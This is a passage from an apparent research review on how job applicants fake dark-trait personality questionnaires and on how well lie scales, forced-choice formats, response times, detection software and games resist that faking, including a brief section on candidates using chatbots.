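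If every candidate's score falls by the same amount, the screener can lower the cut-off by that amount and flag the same people as before, for instance by setting it from the scores of earlier applicants instead of volunteers. A lower cut-off won't flag the same people if some candidates lower their scores more than others. The table applies both possibilities to the base case from the previous section, in which 40 of 1,000 candidates have the trait.

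| Who lowers their score by 0.40 | Cut-off | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Original | 32 | 8 | 96 | 25% |
| Everyone | Original | 27 | 13 | 44 | 38% |
| Everyone | Lowered by 0.40 | 32 | 8 | 96 | 25% |
| Only people with the trait | Original | 27 | 13 | 96 | 22% |
| Only people with the trait | Lowered by 0.40 | 32 | 8 | 181 | 15% |

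When everyone fakes equally, a new cut-off restores the original result. When only people with the trait fake, the new cut-off catches them again but wrongly flags 85 more candidates who answered honestly. Real candidates probably fall somewhere between these cases, because people without the trait also want the job but have fewer damaging answers to change.

Faking does seem to change how real applicants rank. In *Do applicants fake?*, researchers asked people who had applied for a job to retake the personality measure from their application, answering honestly. Between 30 and 50 per cent had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a rise the researchers required to rule out chance. The resulting change in order was large enough to affect who would have been hired. Some people may have repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent, which would make these percentages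 too low.

Walker and MacCann's data contain indirect signs of the same thing for dark traits. On the Levenson scale, egocentricity and antisocial tendencies correlated at .36 among students who answered honestly and at .67 among those who wanted the job. The antisocial scores were also more spread out in the second group, although their average was lower. One would expect this if some students improved all their answers and others barely changed theirs, because each student's effort would then affect several scores at once. But the two groups were made up of different students, so the data can't show how any one student's rank changed.

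Other evidence suggests that much of people's ranking stays the same when they answer as applicants. In the experiment by Röhner and colleagues, people's scores on a trait correlated strongly between the honest and the job condition. But even if honest and applicant scores correlated at .70 and followed bell curves, only about 47 of every 100 people in the top tenth on honest answers would still be there as applicants. Some of the others would have dropped out even if they had answered honestly both times, because no questionnaire is perfectly reliable.

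Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, pooled studies that had tested real applicants both with and without something at stake. According to Weissenbacher and colleagues' summary of the 20 studies, applicants' scores had moderately higher averages, slightly less spread and a more consistent rank order in the application setting. A consistent order is not necessarily accurate, because a candidate who fakes in the same way every time can keep the same wrong place.

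Employers mainly need to know whether the scores still predict behaviour. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, a meta-analysis by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found that personality tests predicted consistently better for employees with little at stake than for applicants. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), a review of recent research, concludes that faking lowers the tests' validity but leaves a useful amount of it.

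That conclusion concerns ordinary personality tests and applicants in general, and it is less reassuring for an employer trying to identify a few dangerous people. Suppose a questionnaire measures callousness perfectly in 1,000 candidates, except that the 40 most callous give the answers of an average person. The scores would still correlate at about .90 with true callousness. If honest scores had correlated at .35 with later misconduct, and misconduct rises steadily with callousness, the faked scores would correlate with it at about .32. An employer who checked the test's validity would see almost nothing wrong, although a cut-off set to flag the most callous 4 per cent would miss all 40 of them.

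## Whether people high in dark traits are better at faking

The last calculation assumed that the 40 most callous candidates hid their callousness perfectly. Many psychologists suspect something close to that, because deceitfulness is part of the definition of psychopathy. They suspect that people high in dark traits are more willing to fake, more confident that it will work, and more skilled at it. The evidence is good for willingness, fair for confidence and weak for skill.

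### Willingness and confidence

People who score high on dark traits report lying more. Jonason, Lyons and colleagues (*What a tangled web we weave*) surveyed 447 people and found that those higher in psychopathy and Machiavellianism reported telling more lies. Psychopathic respondents said they more often lied for no reason, and narcissistic ones for personal gain. Baughman, Jonason and colleagues (*Liar liar pants on fire*) found a similar result in 462 people, and those higher in psychopathy also reported more positive feelings about lying. Part of this link arises because Machiavellianism questionnaires already ask people whether they manipulate others.

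Some evidence doesn't depend on self-report. *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (Ray, Hall and colleagues) describes a 1995 study of hospital patients acquitted on grounds of insanity. Patients known to have faked their symptoms scored higher on the PCL-R than the rest. But the PCL-R counts deceitfulness toward the score, so raters who knew about the faking had a reason to score those patients higher.

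Narcissism is the dark trait most clearly linked to confidence in one's own lying. In the survey by Jonason and colleagues, narcissistic people rated themselves as skilled liars. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a review of research on students, reports that narcissism was the only Dark Triad trait associated with believing that one's lies convince others, though the association was weak (β = .14, on a scale similar to a correlation). People high in any of the four dark traits also reported less mental strain and fewer bad feelings when they lied. Calm liars would be especially hard to detect with a polygraph, which records bodily signs of arousal.

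Ray and colleagues summarise a 2000 study by Edens, Buffington and Tomicic as finding that people with high psychopathy scores were more willing to fake mental illness and more confident that they could, but not significantly more successful. Their confidence still matters to a screener, because people who don't expect to get caught will probably try to fake more often, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

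### Beating a questionnaire

In *Psychopathic traits and experimentally induced deception in self-report assessment*, Book, Holden and colleagues (2006) tested faking skill directly. They gave 201 undergraduates Levenson's psychopathy scale under ordinary instructions, then randomly assigned each student to fake good or fake bad on another questionnaire, the Holden Psychological Screening Inventory. Students who faked good without detection had significantly higher psychopathy scores than those who got caught. Among students who faked bad, psychopathy scores did not differ significantly between those who got caught and those who didn't.

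The students rated their psychopathy before they had any reason to fake, so faking could not have lowered those scores. But a student who ignored the instruction to fake and answered truthfully might also have escaped detection, and people high in psychopathy may be more inclined to ignore instructions. Escaping detection is also not enough for a candidate, whose answers must impress the employer.

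MacNeil (2008), in *The Dark Triad and Faking Ability on Self-Report Personality Inventories*, ran three studies, and their results for faking good conflict.

| Participants | Task | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 male federal offenders | Fake personality questionnaires | Successful fakers planned ahead less and were less calm under stress | Not tested | Not tested |
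| 166 undergraduates | Fake personality questionnaires, scored in three ways | Predicted success on one of three | Predicted success on two of three | No link |
| 32 undergraduates, judged by 134 others | Present themselves well on video | More believable than the control group | Less successful than the control group | More believable than the control group |

The offenders who faked successfully scored higher on "carefree nonplanfulness", a failure to think ahead, and lower on "stress immunity", or calmness under pressure. This doesn't fit the popular picture of a psychopathic deceiver as cool and calculating. Among the undergraduates, Machiavellianism was the best predictor of success on paper but a handicap on video.

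Three of the nine comparisons in the second study were positive, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. This is mild evidence of a real advantage, though the three scoring methods were probably applied to the same answers and so tended to agree. The video study had only about eight speakers in each group, so one or two persuasive people could account for a difference, no matter how many judges rated them.

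*Psychopathy and deception*, a thesis from the University of Alabama, suggests instead that psychopathy does not make people better at faking. It used the MMPI-2-RF, a clinical personality inventory with built-in scales for detecting distorted answers. Among people who exaggerated symptoms, those higher in psychopathy were no better at avoiding detection. Of the two scales meant to detect people who hide their problems, one worked equally well whatever a person's level of psychopathy. The other was better at detecting people high in "meanness", the callous part of psychopathy, than people low in it.

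### Why desirability scales cannot settle the question

Ray and colleagues pooled 45 studies in which people had filled in both a psychopathy questionnaire and a desirability scale. Desirability scales ask about virtues that hardly anyone has and faults that hardly anyone lacks, so people who claim to be nearly perfect score high. If psychopathic people described themselves more favorably than others do, one might expect the two scores to rise together.

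People high in psychopathy did not score higher on measures of faking good. The average correlation with these measures was −.11 for overall psychopathy and −.16 for its impulsive, antisocial side, and there was no link with its cold, dominant side. Ray and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overstated the danger of such faking, since psychopathic people are often willing to admit unflattering things about themselves.

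Psychopathy and social desirability scores both come from the same person's answers. A callous man who fakes well denies being callous and claims to be virtuous, so he scores low on psychopathy and high on desirability. Effective fakers push the correlation between the two scores down, which makes it seem that psychopathic people don't fake.

We can use a simple model to estimate how strong this effect could be. In the model, each person's faking lowers their psychopathy score by as many points as it raises their desirability score. The amount of faking varies half as much between people as honest scores do, and honest scores on the two scales are unrelated.

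| How people fake | Correlation between the two recorded scores |
|---|---|
| Nobody fakes | 0 |
| Some fake more than others, regardless of psychopathy | −.20 |
| More psychopathic people fake more (r = .25) | −.11 |
| More psychopathic people fake much more (r = .50) | 0 |

In this model, the correlation of −.11 that Ray and colleagues found would appear if psychopathic people faked more than others. It would turn positive only if the link between psychopathy and faking were stronger than .50. The model doesn't prove that they faked more, because the same correlation could arise without any faking. Ray and colleagues point out that desirability scales partly measure conscientiousness and emotional stability, which impulsive psychopathic people tend to lack.

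They also acknowledge that there is no "ground truth" to check the answers against, and that very psychopathic people might behave differently from the rest. The participants answered in research settings, with promises of confidentiality and nothing obvious to gain by lying. The results varied widely with the desirability scale used. The average correlation with overall psychopathy was −.38 for a defensiveness scale from a questionnaire on criminal thinking, and .04 for a scale built into one of the psychopathy questionnaires.

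Ratings by other people provide a check on self-reports, because candidates can't directly change what someone else writes about them. Ray and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Miller, Jones and Lynam that found considerable agreement between people's own psychopathy ratings and those of people who knew them. This suggests that many psychopathic people can describe themselves accurately when they choose to, but it doesn't show whether they would do so on a job application.

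### Lying face to face

General research on lying avoids this circularity in another way, because the experimenter knows which statements are lies. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues had 75 adults state their real opinions on topics such as nuclear power and then sit in groups of five. On each turn, one person received a tablet prompt to argue truthfully or falsely for 20 to 30 seconds, and the other four judged whether the speaker was lying. Everyone told eight truths and eight lies, and the best liars and best judges could win £50.

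Wright and colleagues measured lying skill by how hard it was for the others to tell a person's lies from the same person's truths. Skill correlated at .10 with Machiavellianism, .06 with psychopathy and −.05 with narcissism, with signs set so that a positive number means a better liar. None of these differs reliably from zero, but with 75 people, the true correlation for Machiavellianism could plausibly be anywhere from about −.13 to .32. The experiment therefore makes a large advantage unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

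People who found lying more acceptable were better at it (r = .25). Wright and colleagues suggest that such people lie more and so get more practice. They found little support for the idea that these people lie better because they feel less guilt and anxiety. But this was one of 20 correlations they tested between questionnaires and performance, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. If practice mattered a great deal, Machiavellian people should also have done better, since they record more lies in diary studies than others do.

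Self-deceivers were less believable than others, whether they were lying or telling the truth. This counts against the theory that self-deception makes people better at deceiving others. The finding is less relevant to a grandiose candidate who sincerely overrates his own leadership, because the participants lied about their opinions, not their talents.

Older experiments on Machiavellianism had conflicting results. Wright and colleagues list a 1970 study in which highly Machiavellian people lied more convincingly and five other studies that did not find this. They also list a 1979 study that did find it and a 1986 study that failed to replicate it. A 1981 meta-analysis by Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal found no evidence that highly Machiavellian people were more skilled at lying.

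Newer tests also show little sign of special skill. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* notes that Michels and colleagues (2020) found no relation between the Dark Triad and the ability to lie undetected, although people high in these traits think they are good at it. In *Die dunkle Triade der Persönlichkeit*, a German dissertation of seven studies, Michels (2021) concludes that the Dark Triad's links to abilities and success are mostly weak and tend to be slightly negative.

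Researchers also had 80 inmates of a Romanian maximum-security prison and 60 people from the community play the opinion game. In *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*, Dolan (2025) reports that inmates with higher dark factor scores were worse at spotting lies. Difficulty describing one's own feelings was the trait associated with lying less convincingly. However, prison studies leave out offenders who were never caught, and they may be better deceivers.

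All these games test short lies told to strangers about unimportant matters. None tests whether someone can keep up a false impression for months or years, as a candidate for a powerful post may have to. But in the experiment by Wright and colleagues, the judges were right only 51.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A candidate high in dark traits needs no special talent to tell ordinary lies to people this poor at detecting them.

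### What does predict faking ability

If dark traits don't make people much better at faking, something else must explain why some people fake well. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) argue in *The “g” in Faking* that earlier research mostly measured how much people change their answers rather than how well they do it. Someone who claims every virtue to the highest degree fakes a lot but may fake badly, because jobs don't call for every quality equally.

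To measure skill, Geiger and colleagues needed a correct answer for each job, which they took from a large database where people rate how much their occupation requires various qualities. For pilots, the average rating was 4.7 out of 5 for self-control but 3.5 for innovation. In an online study, 210 people imagined applying for jobs as a pilot, a tour guide and a television or radio announcer, and filled in two personality questionnaires for each job.

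Geiger and colleagues then scored the answers in two ways. "Shape" is the correlation between a person's answers and the ideal profile, so it is high if the person knows which qualities matter most. "Elevation" is the gap between the person's average answer and the ideal average. The participants also took tests of general knowledge, abstract reasoning and the ability to recognise emotions in faces.

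General knowledge was the strongest predictor of shape (.50), followed by recognising emotions (.32) and general mental ability (.22). Together they explained 39 per cent of the differences between people in shape, but almost none in elevation. Intelligent people seem to know better than others what an employer values most, but not how strongly to claim it. The individual figures are uncertain, and the true value for general knowledge could be anywhere from .04 upwards. A person's shape score on one task was also a weak predictor of their score on another.

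In *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, a later study, Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm compared faking ability with other social and emotional skills. They regard the links as meaningful, but the correlations were small after controlling for general mental ability.

Knowing what a job requires probably helps less on a dark trait questionnaire. Candidates can deny that they enjoy hurting people without any insight into the job, but they need some to judge how much ambition or confidence to claim. Statements about ambition and confidence are the ones on which job seekers raised their scores in the experiments described earlier, and a good score on them may partly reflect the candidate's intelligence.

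Dark candidates don't tend to be more intelligent than other people, so intelligence doesn't give them an advantage in faking. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychology research, compares two meta-analyses of the Dark Triad and general intelligence. The correlations ran from −.05 to .03 in a 2013 meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues, and from −.06 to .08 in Michels's *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*. Even at .08, only about 53 of every 100 people with above-average scores on the trait would have above-average intelligence. In the website's own sample of 701 people, those high in narcissism (r = −.20) and sadism (r = −.24) tended to have lower intelligence, while Machiavellianism was unrelated to intelligence.

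### Candidates in the last round

Most of this evidence comes from students and other volunteers, whose abilities vary widely. Finalists for a top post have already been through years of exams, promotions and interviews, which remove most people of ordinary ability. So even if people high in dark traits are no cleverer than others on average, those who become finalists are probably very able.

As a rough estimate from Geiger and colleagues' figures, assuming normal distributions, people in the top 5 per cent for general mental ability would average about 0.45 standard deviations above the population mean on "shape", the better-explained side of faking ability. The typical member of this group would be ahead of about 67 per cent of the population. If the organisation had selected on the best combination of knowledge, reasoning and reading emotions, the typical finalist would be ahead of about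 90 per cent. The other finalists would be just as able to fake, but fewer of them would have anything serious to hide.

Earlier rounds of screening can also create a link between dark traits and skill at faking that did not exist among the applicants. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants are dangerously callous, the rest are not, and half of each group are good at faking. A first screen passes 90 per cent of the callous people who fake well and 20 per cent of those who fake badly. It passes nearly all the other applicants, however well they fake, because their honest answers are acceptable.

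Of the 40 callous applicants, 18 good fakers and 4 poor ones pass the screen. Good fakers make up 82 per cent of the remaining callous candidates but only about half of the others, because the screen selects for faking skill only among callous applicants. A researcher who tested the original 1,000 would find no relation between callousness and faking ability, but an interviewer who met only those who passed would find a strong one.

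This also weakens any later test that applicants can fake with the same skill. The first screen caught 18 of the 40 callous applicants, or 45 per cent. A second screen of the same kind would catch only about 5 of the remaining 22, or 23 per cent. The two screens together would still miss 17 of the 40, and about 16 of those would be good fakers.

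## Ways of making questionnaires harder to fake

A second ordinary questionnaire adds little, because it tends to miss the same skilled fakers as the first. Psychologists have instead tried to change the questionnaire. Warnings are meant to make candidates less willing to fake, while forced-choice formats and games are meant to give them less opportunity. Lie scales, overclaiming tests, response times and pattern-detecting software are used to catch candidates who have faked. According to *Lying on the Dissection Table* (Röhner, Thoss and Schütz, 2022), psychologists have worked on detecting faking for more than 100 years, but no detection procedure has won wide acceptance.

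Academic researchers can remove the motive to fake by making answers anonymous. In one technique, each respondent privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully after heads and says yes after tails. If 60 per cent say yes, about 50 of those 60 points come from tails and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent of people would truthfully say yes. But the researcher never learns who those people are, so the technique cannot be used to screen individual candidates.

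### Warnings

Employers can warn candidates that anyone caught faking will, for example, be removed from the selection. Warnings cost almost nothing, but they only work on people who believe them and care about the consequences. Young (2018), in *Faking Resistance of a Forced-Choice Measure of the Dark Triad*, cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which warnings had no effect on people high in psychopathy. She adds that most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where participants have no job to lose.

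A warning against faking could make a screen worse if it persuaded only candidates without the trait to answer honestly. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the original cut-off wrongly flagged 44 people when everyone faked and 96 when only those with the trait did. Such a warning would therefore more than double the number of people wrongly flagged, without catching anyone extra.

### Lie scales

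An employer who warns candidates against faking also needs a way to detect it, or the warning is a bluff. The usual tool is a lie scale, another name for the desirability scales described earlier. The employer can reject high scorers, who claim to be nearly perfect, or use the lie score to correct scores on the rest of the questionnaire.

In a made-up example of a correction, all scores run from 1 to 5 and the average score on the lie scale is 3. The employer adds half a point to a candidate's callousness score for every point they score above 3 on the lie scale, and subtracts half a point for every point below 3.

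| Candidate | Recorded callousness | Lie score | Corrected callousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and unusually scrupulous | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Fairly callous and frank about it | 2.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Very callous, denies it but admits small faults | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The correction makes the kindest candidate look the most callous and doesn't change the score of the one who faked with some care. Real corrections have similar problems. Röhner and colleagues cite the criticism that lie scales cast suspicion on conscientious people, who really do have few of the listed faults. They also cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which Lanz and colleagues concluded that such scales are unsuitable for measuring faking. Young adds that a correction removes part of the trait from the score along with the faking, which can lower the questionnaire's validity.

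Removing people who actually faked seems to help. Young describes a 2011 study by Peterson and colleagues, who compared each person's answers under honest and faking conditions. When they left out the people who had changed their answers, conscientiousness was more closely related to misconduct at work. Employers can't use this method because they have no honest answers to compare with.

### Overclaiming tests

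A candidate with a near-perfect score on a lie scale might be telling the truth. An overclaiming test avoids this problem by including questions to which the screener knows the answer. For example, Paulhus and Williams asked their students how familiar they were with 72 real items and 18 invented ones.

Suppose two candidates each claim to know 60 of the 72 real entries (83 per cent). One also claims to know 2 of the 18 invented entries (11 per cent), so her claims mostly reflect knowledge. The other claims to know 15 of the 18 (83 per cent). He is as likely to claim to know an invented entry as a real one, so his claims give no evidence of knowledge.

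However, people do not always overclaim deliberately. Among those students, overclaiming was weakly linked to narcissism but not to Machiavellianism, so a test like this may catch a candidate who sincerely overrates himself but miss one who plans his deception.

The subject of the list also matters. An applicant to a fire service has a reason to claim knowledge of rescue equipment, but not of poetry, so an employer probably needs a separate list for each kind of job. Even then, a callous candidate might deny being callous but see no need to exaggerate his knowledge, so a clean result is little evidence that he answered the personality questions honestly.

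### How forced choice works

On an ordinary questionnaire, a candidate can deny every unpleasant statement. A forced-choice questionnaire presents statements in pairs or small groups, and the candidate must choose the one that describes them best. To build one for the Dark Triad, Young collected a large pool of statements and had experts judge which trait each belonged to. Other experts rated how socially desirable each statement was, and she paired statements with similar ratings. In one pair, people choose between lacking remorse and being willing to act unethically to succeed. Neither is flattering, so in theory a candidate may as well pick the truer one.

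The difficulty is that the scoring can give very different candidates the same result. Suppose each group has one statement for narcissism, one for Machiavellianism and one for psychopathy. The statement most like the candidate earns 3 points, the least like them earns 1, and the other earns 2, so everybody's total over ten groups is 60. A ruthless candidate might agree strongly with all the statements, but most with those on narcissism and least with those on psychopathy. A kind candidate might reject them all, but rank them in the same order. Both get 30 for narcissism, 20 for Machiavellianism and 10 for psychopathy.

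Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which trait is strongest within a person, not whether the person has more of it than someone else. They also distort the correlations between traits. If three scores always add up to the same total and have the same variance, their average correlation has to be −.50, even though dark traits rise and fall together. Ipsative scoring removes the general level of darkness that the dark factor D describes, which is a serious loss for a screener.

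One remedy is quasi-ipsative scoring, in which the totals can differ between people, for instance because some statements don't count towards the score. Another is to use an item-response model, which estimates the hidden trait levels that would make a person's choices most likely. In simplified form, the model calculates a number z for each pair:

z = m + (a × A) − (b × B)

A and B are the person's levels on the two traits. The weights a and b measure how strongly each statement reflects its trait, and m measures how much more attractive the first statement is to people in general. The chance that the person chooses the first statement rises with z, from 50 per cent at z = 0 to 84 per cent at z = 1.

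If both weights are 1 and m is 0, z is A − B. Someone two standard deviations above average on both traits and someone two below on both each have a z of 0, so their choices can't distinguish them. If the second statement is reversed, so that agreeing with it means having less of the trait, b becomes −1 and z becomes A + B. The first person then has a z of 4 and the second a z of −4.

A reversed statement reveals how dark a person is overall, but it also makes the questionnaire easier to fake. A candidate who has to choose between lacking remorse and hating to hurt people knows which answer the employer wants. Young argues that the pairs recommended by the developers of these models are easier to fake because they are hard to match for desirability. Only one of the 18 pairs she kept combined an ordinary statement with a reversed one, and both of its statements were about narcissism. Unequal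 weights also provide some information about the overall level, but less than a reversed statement does.

### What forced choice achieves

Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, pooled 82 samples totaling 106,266 people. They concluded that forced-choice questionnaires resist faking and that quasi-ipsative ones resist it best. The figures in their abstract come from experiments in which the same people answered honestly and then faked. After correction for measurement error, conscientiousness scores rose by 0.49 standard deviations on quasi-ipsative questionnaires and by 1.27 on ipsative ones. But the ipsative figure comes from only 366 people, and among real applicants scores were inflated more on quasi-ipsative questionnaires than on ipsative ones. The table shows how far applicants scored above people with less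 at stake, before any correction.

| Trait | Ordinary questionnaires | Quasi-ipsative | Ipsative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.37 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.14 |

Quasi-ipsative questionnaires seem to remove most of the inflation in emotional stability scores but almost none in conscientiousness scores, and Martínez and Salgado describe conscientiousness as the best personality predictor of job performance. The ipsative column is harder to interpret because everyone's total is fixed. A candidate who pushes one trait up has to push others down, so the average change across traits will be close to zero however much people fake.

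The figures also depend heavily on a few large samples. The quasi-ipsative figure for agreeableness comes from 87,627 applicants in five samples, while the one for extraversion comes from 6,866 applicants in eight. Martínez and Salgado found a similar weakness in an earlier meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow, which was dominated by one military study of more than 120,000 people. The supposedly honest group in that study took the questionnaire alongside real selection tests, without being told it was only for research. They probably faked too, which would make the difference between the groups look small.

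Martínez and Salgado cite earlier meta-analyses in which quasi-ipsative questionnaires predicted job performance better than ordinary ones. It is less clear whether item-response models improve prediction further. In one study they cite, the models did slightly better than simple scoring, and in two others the models did worse. All this evidence concerns the Big Five, where most statements describe good qualities and designers can find equally attractive pairs more easily than for dark traits.

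### A forced-choice Dark Triad questionnaire

Young tested the format on dark traits with American workers recruited online. They rated her statements on an ordinary agreement scale and chose between them in pairs. They did both honestly, then again as if they were ideal job applicants, with the chance of a $10 bonus for the best faked score. At least a week later they reported their misconduct at work. She analysed the answers of 705 people and scored the forced choices with two item-response models. The table shows how far the average score moved when people faked, in standard deviations of the honest scores.

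| Trait | Ordinary version | Forced choice, pairwise preference model | Forced choice, Thurstonian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | +1.13 | +1.22 | +1.35 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.89 |
| Psychopathy | −0.36 | −0.50 | −1.17 |

Forced choice did not reduce faking, and on most comparisons it allowed significantly more. The two models also gave different estimates of how much people faked psychopathy, although both used the same choices. The second model's estimate was more than twice the first's.

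The pairs failed because their statements weren't equally attractive to someone who wanted a job. In the seven kept pairs that set narcissism against another trait, between 59 and 78 per cent of people who were faking chose the narcissistic statement. The experts had rated how desirable the statements were in general, but desirability can depend on the job. Young's example is a statement that people stupid enough to be cheated deserve it, which the experts rated 1.17 out of 5 for desirability. Someone who imagined a sales job might have thought it an advantage.

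In her study, psychopathy scores on the ordinary version correlated with misconduct at .35 when people answered honestly and at .20 when they faked. On the forced-choice version, the correlation was about .22 in both conditions. Faking therefore didn't weaken the forced-choice correlation, but that correlation was lower to begin with, and the two versions predicted misconduct about equally well when people faked.

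With the Thurstonian model, narcissism's correlation with misconduct was .10 when people answered honestly and −.16 when they faked. An employer who used the faked scores to reject applicants high in narcissism would tend to hire people who misbehaved more than those rejected.

Faking also changed people's rankings far more than the changes in the averages suggest. Honest and faked psychopathy scores correlated at only .32 on the ordinary version, and at .28 or .38 on the forced-choice version, depending on the model. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .32 means that only about 23 of every 100 people in the top tenth on honest answers would still be there after faking, compared with 10 by chance. Participants were trying to win a prize for faking, so real applicants would probably change their answers less. Participants also answered honestly first every time, which could have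 affected their later answers.

Forced choice may still work, even though one questionnaire using it failed. In the experiment that found warnings useless against people high in psychopathy, forced choice reduced faking. A designer could have people in the relevant occupation rate how attractive the statements are, or pair each dark statement with an equally unattractive but harmless weakness, such as untidiness. Either method would take a lot of work for each type of job, and an employer would still need to test the questionnaire on people trying to beat it.

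### Response times and faked answer patterns

Computers can record how long a candidate takes to respond to each statement. One theory is that people presenting a spotless image answer quickly when a reply fits that image and hesitate when it doesn't. Röhner and colleagues caution that such methods work only under certain measurement conditions. Reading speed, tiredness and a slow internet connection also affect response times.

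Some tests use reaction times to measure the trait itself. In an implicit association test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. In one version, they sort words about themselves together with words such as "strong-willed", then together with words such as "aimless". Being faster with the first combination counts as a sign of conscientiousness. People can fake these tests by controlling their speed, though psychologists once believed this was impossible. In a 2005 study that Röhner and colleagues cite, experts who examined detailed records of these tests could not pick out the fakers better than chance.

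Röhner and colleagues used machine learning to detect faking. They reanalysed data from 1,039 people, nearly all of them students, who had answered questionnaires and implicit tests on extraversion, conscientiousness, self-esteem and enjoyment of thinking. After a first round of honest answers, the researchers randomly assigned people to fake high scores, fake low scores or answer normally. They trained three kinds of program on labelled examples of faked and honest answers, then tested the programs on answers not used in training.

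The programs' accuracy at detecting faking ranged from chance to 100 per cent, depending on the conditions. They were better at detecting people who faked low scores than people who faked high ones. On the questionnaires, the full pattern of answers was no more useful than the total score. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did as well as the more complex random forest, and both did better than XGBoost. The features that best revealed faking also varied between conditions, which suggests that people fake in several ways.

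These results are less encouraging for dark traits than they seem. A student who pretends to be lazy and unsociable gives answers that few honest students give, so the program can detect the pattern. But a callous candidate who denies being callous gives the same answers as a kind person. Students who answered honestly in Walker and MacCann's study averaged close to the minimum on one psychopathy scale, so the minimum score is not unusual enough to be evidence of faking.

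Programs that detect faking can easily seem better than they are. Calanna and colleagues (2020) reported that machine learning identified fakers better than a questionnaire's lie scale did. But Röhner and colleagues point out that, for most of the data, Calanna and colleagues had used the lie scale itself to decide who counted as a faker, so the programs had partly learned to reproduce its results.

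Even accurate detection of faking would not identify the candidates with dark traits, since many ordinary applicants fake as well. Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidates have a dark trait and all of them fake, as do 40 per cent of the other 960. A program that catches 80 per cent of fakers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people would flag 32 candidates with the trait and about 365 without it, so only about 8 per cent of those flagged would have the trait.

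### Games

A test can also put candidates in a situation and record what they choose. Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, added a dark-trait measure to a computer game called VASSIP. The player gets a job on a space base whose security is under threat. At several points, the player chooses among three responses that represent low, medium and high levels of dark personality. The whole game, which also measures the Big Five, takes about 15 minutes.

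Navas and colleagues tested the game on 395 workers in Spain. Scores in the game correlated at .40 with self-reported sadism, .35 with Machiavellianism, .23 with narcissism and .19 with psychopathy. The game scores also correlated at .20 with misconduct against the organisation and .18 with misconduct against people. The ordinary questionnaire did better. Its psychopathy scores correlated at .36 with misconduct against the organisation and .27 with misconduct against people, and its sadism scores correlated at .37 with both. Once Navas and colleagues took the Big Five into account, the game no longer helped to predict misconduct.

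Even these modest figures are probably too high. Navas and colleagues wrote 15 scenarios, kept 12 after consulting experts, and then kept the 5 that worked best in the sample. Some scenarios will have worked well by luck, and the researchers acknowledge that a new sample might give weaker results.

Navas and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the game is harder to fake. People who played before filling in the questionnaires did score slightly higher on dark personality than people who played afterwards (d = 0.17), which the researchers see as a possible sign that games resist faking. But the questionnaires may instead have alerted the second group to what the game was measuring. If so, a job applicant who already expects a personality test might be just as guarded.

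The story hides the purpose of the test better than a list of statements does, but the choices may still reveal it. Navas and colleagues kept a scenario only if four experts agreed reasonably well on which response was the darkest. If the experts could tell, many candidates probably can too. Changing only the story is unlikely to solve this. A game that records something less obvious, such as how players divide resources when they think nobody is checking, might do better, but it would take longer to build and validate.

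### Candidates who use a chatbot

Most of this research measured people faking without help. Martínez and Salgado stopped searching for studies in February 2020, and the data that Röhner and colleagues reanalysed date from 2018 or earlier. Today a candidate who takes a test at home can have a chatbot choose the answers. The effects described here are predicted from how each defence works, not measured.

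Chatbots may have the largest effect on candidates who used to fake badly. A chatbot can give anyone the general knowledge that helped people in the study by Geiger and colleagues see which qualities a job requires. In the example at the end of the previous section, the first screen caught 18 of the 40 callous applicants. If chatbots helped all 40 fake as well as the skilled half, the screen would catch only 4.

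Forced choice relies on candidates finding it hard to tell which statement in a pair looks better for the job. Language models are well suited to comparing two statements with a job description, so a candidate who used one could probably exploit any remaining difference in attractiveness. Only a perfectly matched pair would be safe, and Young's results show how hard such pairs are to make. Lie scales and overclaiming tests depend on candidates not recognising a trap, so they would fail against a chatbot that could identify the published scales or check whether a listed item exists.

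Response times might reveal that a candidate is copying questions into another program, but not whether the candidate is callous. Software trained to detect faking by people might also miss machine-generated answers, which could follow a different pattern.

Supervised testing is the most direct defence. An employer can let candidates take a test at home and then retest the finalists under supervision, without phones. A large difference between the two results would be a reason to ask questions. But supervision does not stop ordinary faking, because a candidate who remembers which statements to deny can deny them again.

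### Comparing the methods

The table rates how well each method protects a dark-trait questionnaire against faking. Where direct evidence is lacking, the rating is a judgement based on how the method works.

| Method | Faking that remains | Effect on predicting behaviour | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Probably most of it among people high in psychopathy | Could get worse if only other candidates respond | Very cheap |
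| Lie scales | High: careful fakers avoid impossible claims | Correcting scores can lower it | Cheap, but casts suspicion on scrupulous people |
| Overclaiming tests | High among candidates who don't exaggerate their knowledge | Little reason to expect a gain, as the test does not measure callousness | Needs a new list for each kind of job |
| Forced choice | Lower on most Big Five traits, but no lower in Young's Dark Triad test | Good for the Big Five, no clear gain for dark traits | Hard to build, and each job may need its own pairs |
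| Response times | Uncertain | Uncertain | Needs computer testing under steady conditions |
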